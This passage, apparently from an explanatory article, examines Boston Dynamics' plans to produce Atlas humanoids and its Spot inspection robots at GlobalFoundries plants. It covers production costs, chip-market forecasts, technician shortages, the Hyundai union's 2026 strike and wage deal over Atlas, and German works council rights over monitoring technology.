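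Atlas production is also far below 30,000 a year. Pearl cites a report from May that Boston Dynamics was making only four of the robots a month. The higher rate would require 2,500 a month, or 625 times as many. To reach it by the end of 2028, the company would have to double its monthly output about every three months and ten days.

Cost is another obstacle. Pearl cites expert estimates that an Atlas costs $130,000 to $140,000 to build, and that this could fall to $30,000 once the company has made 50,000. At the current cost, building 25,000 robots would take at least $3.25 billion, almost the value that SoftBank's sale implies for the whole company. At $30,000 each, the total would be $750 million, but most of the 25,000 would have to be built before the cost fell that far.

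Even if it buys few robots, a customer like GlobalFoundries could help Boston Dynamics find out whether Atlas is useful outside car plants before Hyundai pays for a factory on this scale.

### The Waltham expansion and a new chief executive

The planned robotics centre in Waltham is a firmer commitment than the 30,000 robots, because Boston Dynamics has a building and a budget. The 323,000-square-foot (30,000-square-metre) site will bring together work from three nearby locations, including manufacturing and staff training. Massachusetts awarded the company $25 million towards it, or $20,000 for each of the 1,250 planned jobs. The company plans to move in in stages from mid-2027, so the Atlas trial should start before the new centre opens.

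Rohit Prasad took over as chief executive in October, after other senior executives had left. Aaron Saunders, the chief technology officer, left in November 2025 and joined Google DeepMind, according to The Robot Report. Robert Playter, the previous chief executive, resigned early in 2026, and Amanda McMaster led the company in the interim. Pearl mentions a Semafor headline that called the departures a "C-suite exodus".

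Prasad ran a team of thousands at Amazon, but his experience is mainly in AI, and he has not led a robot maker before. His appointment fits a company that wants Atlas to learn new tasks quickly. It is less obviously suited to building 2,500 robots a month, where Hyundai's carmaking experience should help more.

### GlobalFoundries wants to sell chips for robots

Robots in its own plants would benefit GlobalFoundries directly by reducing downtime, though the company has not published how much Spot has saved. It could also earn money from robots in other companies' plants because, like STMicroelectronics, it uses humanoids and hopes to supply the companies that make them.

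GlobalFoundries' chief technology officer, Gregg Bartlett, lists sensing, thinking, acting and communicating as the basic abilities of physical AI in The Star's *GlobalFoundries to equip humanoid robots with AI*. GlobalFoundries offers technology for each of these. A humanoid needs chips that read its sensors, control the power to its motors and connect it to other machines. Many of these chips don't require the most advanced manufacturing, so a foundry can compete to make them even if it doesn't make the fastest AI processors.

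Bartlett says the company has worked in this area for several years and wants to become a broader technology provider rather than only a contract manufacturer. He expects a "massive ramp-up" in the next five years.

The article also gives a Bank of America forecast that annual shipments of humanoids will grow from 20,000 in 2025 to 90,000 in 2026 and 10 million in 2035, an average increase of 86% a year over the ten years. Robotics 24/7 cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of a market worth more than $38 billion in 2035. If both banks were right, and the market were close to $38 billion, the average humanoid would sell for about $3,800, far below the cost that experts expect for Atlas even after 50,000 robots. At least one of the forecasts is probably far off, or the banks are counting different things.

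As a rough estimate, 90,000 humanoid robots would bring GlobalFoundries $45 million if each contained $500 worth of its chips, which is a generous assumption. That is less than 1% of the company's annual revenue of about $7 billion. Ten million robots would bring in $5 billion. Robots could therefore become a significant source of revenue in the 2030s, but they will hardly affect the company's results while the first Atlas trial is running.

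No public evidence shows that GlobalFoundries supplies chips to Boston Dynamics. The Star mentions Boston Dynamics only as one of several companies that offer humanoids, and no supply deal appears in reports on the November agreement. GlobalFoundries' chips could still be inside Atlas, because one of its customers could sell Boston Dynamics a motor controller that contains them.

The trial could help GlobalFoundries' chip business because its engineers would see how much power a humanoid uses, which sensors fail and how quickly its controls have to respond. They would learn more if Boston Dynamics let them examine the robot's electronics, but the companies have not said whether it will.

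### Which hours Spot replaces

Spot spares technicians the work of walking the rounds and taking readings, but they still do the repairs, and the time saved is modest. Under the assumptions in the break-even example for Singapore, if technicians would otherwise have taken every reading, the two robots would save about 2,000 hours a year, or one full-time job, after subtracting the time needed to run them. If technicians used to make the round only once a week, the saving would be about 260 hours.

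A fab runs day and night, so several shift teams would share this saving. GlobalFoundries could use it to catch up on postponed repairs, to reduce overtime or to leave a post empty when someone retires. These choices would affect workers very differently, even though the robots would do the same job.

Spot also creates work, such as recording its routes and checking its readings against the gauges. A technician who knows the pumps is well suited to this work but would need training in the software. Atlas would add other tasks, such as demonstrating a job while wearing a headset and taking over when the robot gets stuck. Hyundai's centre in Georgia already employs trainers for this kind of work, but it isn't clear how many a plant would need once its robots were trained.

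Technicians on inspection rounds may also notice problems they weren't sent to check, such as a burning smell or an unfamiliar rattle, and new staff learn the layout of the plant by walking through it. If Spot did all the rounds, GlobalFoundries might need to give trainees another way to gain this experience.

GlobalFoundries has not disclosed whether Spot has affected jobs in Singapore or at Burlington, where it has been used for more than four years. Nor has it published a forecast of how Atlas might affect them. The AI training that IT之家 linked to the Atlas project is about employees' skills and includes no commitment to keep a certain number of jobs.

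### Are there enough technicians?

The chip industry usually answers worries about jobs by saying that it can't find enough people. In a widely quoted 2023 study for the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, the consultancy Oxford Economics projected that the US industry would add about 115,000 jobs by 2030 and that 67,000 of them might stay empty, including 26,400 for technicians. The consultancy Deloitte has estimated that the industry worldwide would need more than a million additional skilled workers by 2030, but that figure is for all the additional workers needed, not for jobs that will stay empty.

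Both organisations have an interest in the subject. The association wants public money for training and easier immigration for engineers, and Deloitte advises chip companies. The American estimate is more than three years old and depends on how many of the planned fabs get built. A shortage is plausible because new fabs often open in places with few experienced technicians, but its size is uncertain. Employers can also reduce a shortage by raising pay or training more people.

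Spot could relieve the technician shortage only slightly. If two robots save the equivalent of one technician, making up for 26,400 missing technicians would take almost 53,000 Spots. Even then, the plants would lack people to repair the pumps, because the robots would save only inspection time. Atlas might eventually help with more of the work, so its effect on jobs could be larger.

### Hyundai's union and Atlas

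Hyundai workers in South Korea have already objected to Atlas. In January 2026, soon after the company presented its plans for the robot, their union warned that "not a single robot" could enter a workplace without an agreement between union and management. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026) reports that the union expected "a huge employment shock" and accused the company of using robots to cut labour costs. The union also opposed Hyundai's expansion in the United States, which it saw as a way to move production out of Korea.

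The argument was partly about money. The article gives an estimate of up to 14 million won ($9,500) a year for maintaining a humanoid, far less than a worker costs. That excludes the cost of building the robot, which would add $26,000 a year if it cost $130,000 to build and worked for five years. The union's concern is easier to understand if the cost of building an Atlas does fall to $30,000.

Hyundai replied that robots would mainly do repetitive and dangerous tasks that people avoid. That describes Atlas's first jobs fairly well, but Hyundai also wants the robot to assemble parts from 2030, which is the ordinary work of many union members. The Investor reports that Hyundai has announced no plan to use Atlas in its Korean plants. But according to AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026), the company aims to expand the use of humanoids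 across its production sites.

The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* reports that more than 86% of the roughly 40,000 members of Hyundai Motor's union voted in June for a strike. Strikes in July and August totaled 60 hours and included the first full-day walkout in ten years. Hyundai lost production of about 55,200 vehicles, according to industry estimates in The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). The union also wanted higher bonuses and a later retirement age, so these losses can't all be attributed to the introduction of Atlas.

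The two sides reached a deal on 25 August. On 31 August, 61.55% of the 31,166 members who voted accepted it, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026). On automation, it compares with the union's position in January as follows:

| Subject | Union's position | August agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Introducing robots | Only with the union's agreement | Company shares information on new projects; both sides discuss the effects on employment |
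| Need for the technology | Warned of an "employment shock" | Both sides accept physical AI and robotics as essential to the company's future |
| Jobs | Wanted protection against AI and automation | 500 new technical workers by the end of 2028 |

The union thus gained a right to be informed and consulted, but apparently not the veto it had claimed. In 권 and 황 (2026), *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, analysts see the deal as a compromise between the pace of automation and job security. The 500 posts are a limited safeguard because the workforce could still shrink through retirements alone. If 40,000 members were spread evenly over 35-year careers, more than 1,100 would retire every year.

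Automation can also lower workers' pay without eliminating their jobs. Many production workers earn extra for overtime and night shifts, and they lose that money if a robot takes over those hours. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai's AI-era wage reform faces productivity test*, reports that Hyundai and its union have been reviewing a fixed monthly salary to protect workers' income, and cites experts who warn that such a system should not weaken productivity. Technicians who inspect pumps at night could also lose night-shift pay.

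Hyundai's American plants, which have no unions, have had no similar dispute. Jake Rosenfeld, a sociologist quoted by The Investor, also points to growing employment there. The Metaplant has added over 400 direct workers since March 2025, when it had about 1,200. Growth makes it easier to introduce robots without dismissing anyone, but it can also hide their effect, since a plant may hire fewer people than it would have without them.

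### What a works council could demand in Dresden

German law gives employees more influence over some of these decisions than American law does. Staff at a German company can elect a works council to represent them. Under the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this rule to any equipment capable of such monitoring, even if the employer does not intend to use it that way.

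Spot could well fall under the rule. Its cameras may photograph technicians beside a pump, and the software could record how long they take to respond to an alert. If the Dresden fab has a works council, as most German plants of its size do, GlobalFoundries would probably need an agreement on how it uses this data. The agreement might require the software to blur faces and delete old pictures, or forbid managers from using the records to assess employees.

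Teaching Atlas a task may mean recording an experienced worker's movements in detail, which would raise harder questions. The recordings would show how fast that person works and how many mistakes they make. A council could ask who sees the recordings, whether taking part is voluntary and whether Boston Dynamics may use them to train robots for other customers. The law also entitles the council to an outside expert, at the employer's expense, when it has to assess the use of AI.

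These rights don't let a council block a machine simply because it may replace workers, but if a major change to the plant puts employees at a disadvantage, the council can demand a social plan with measures such as retraining or severance pay. If the council and the company can't agree on monitoring, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. Dresden is one of the two new sites for Spot, so GlobalFoundries may have to settle the question of monitoring there well before it decides where to test Atlas.
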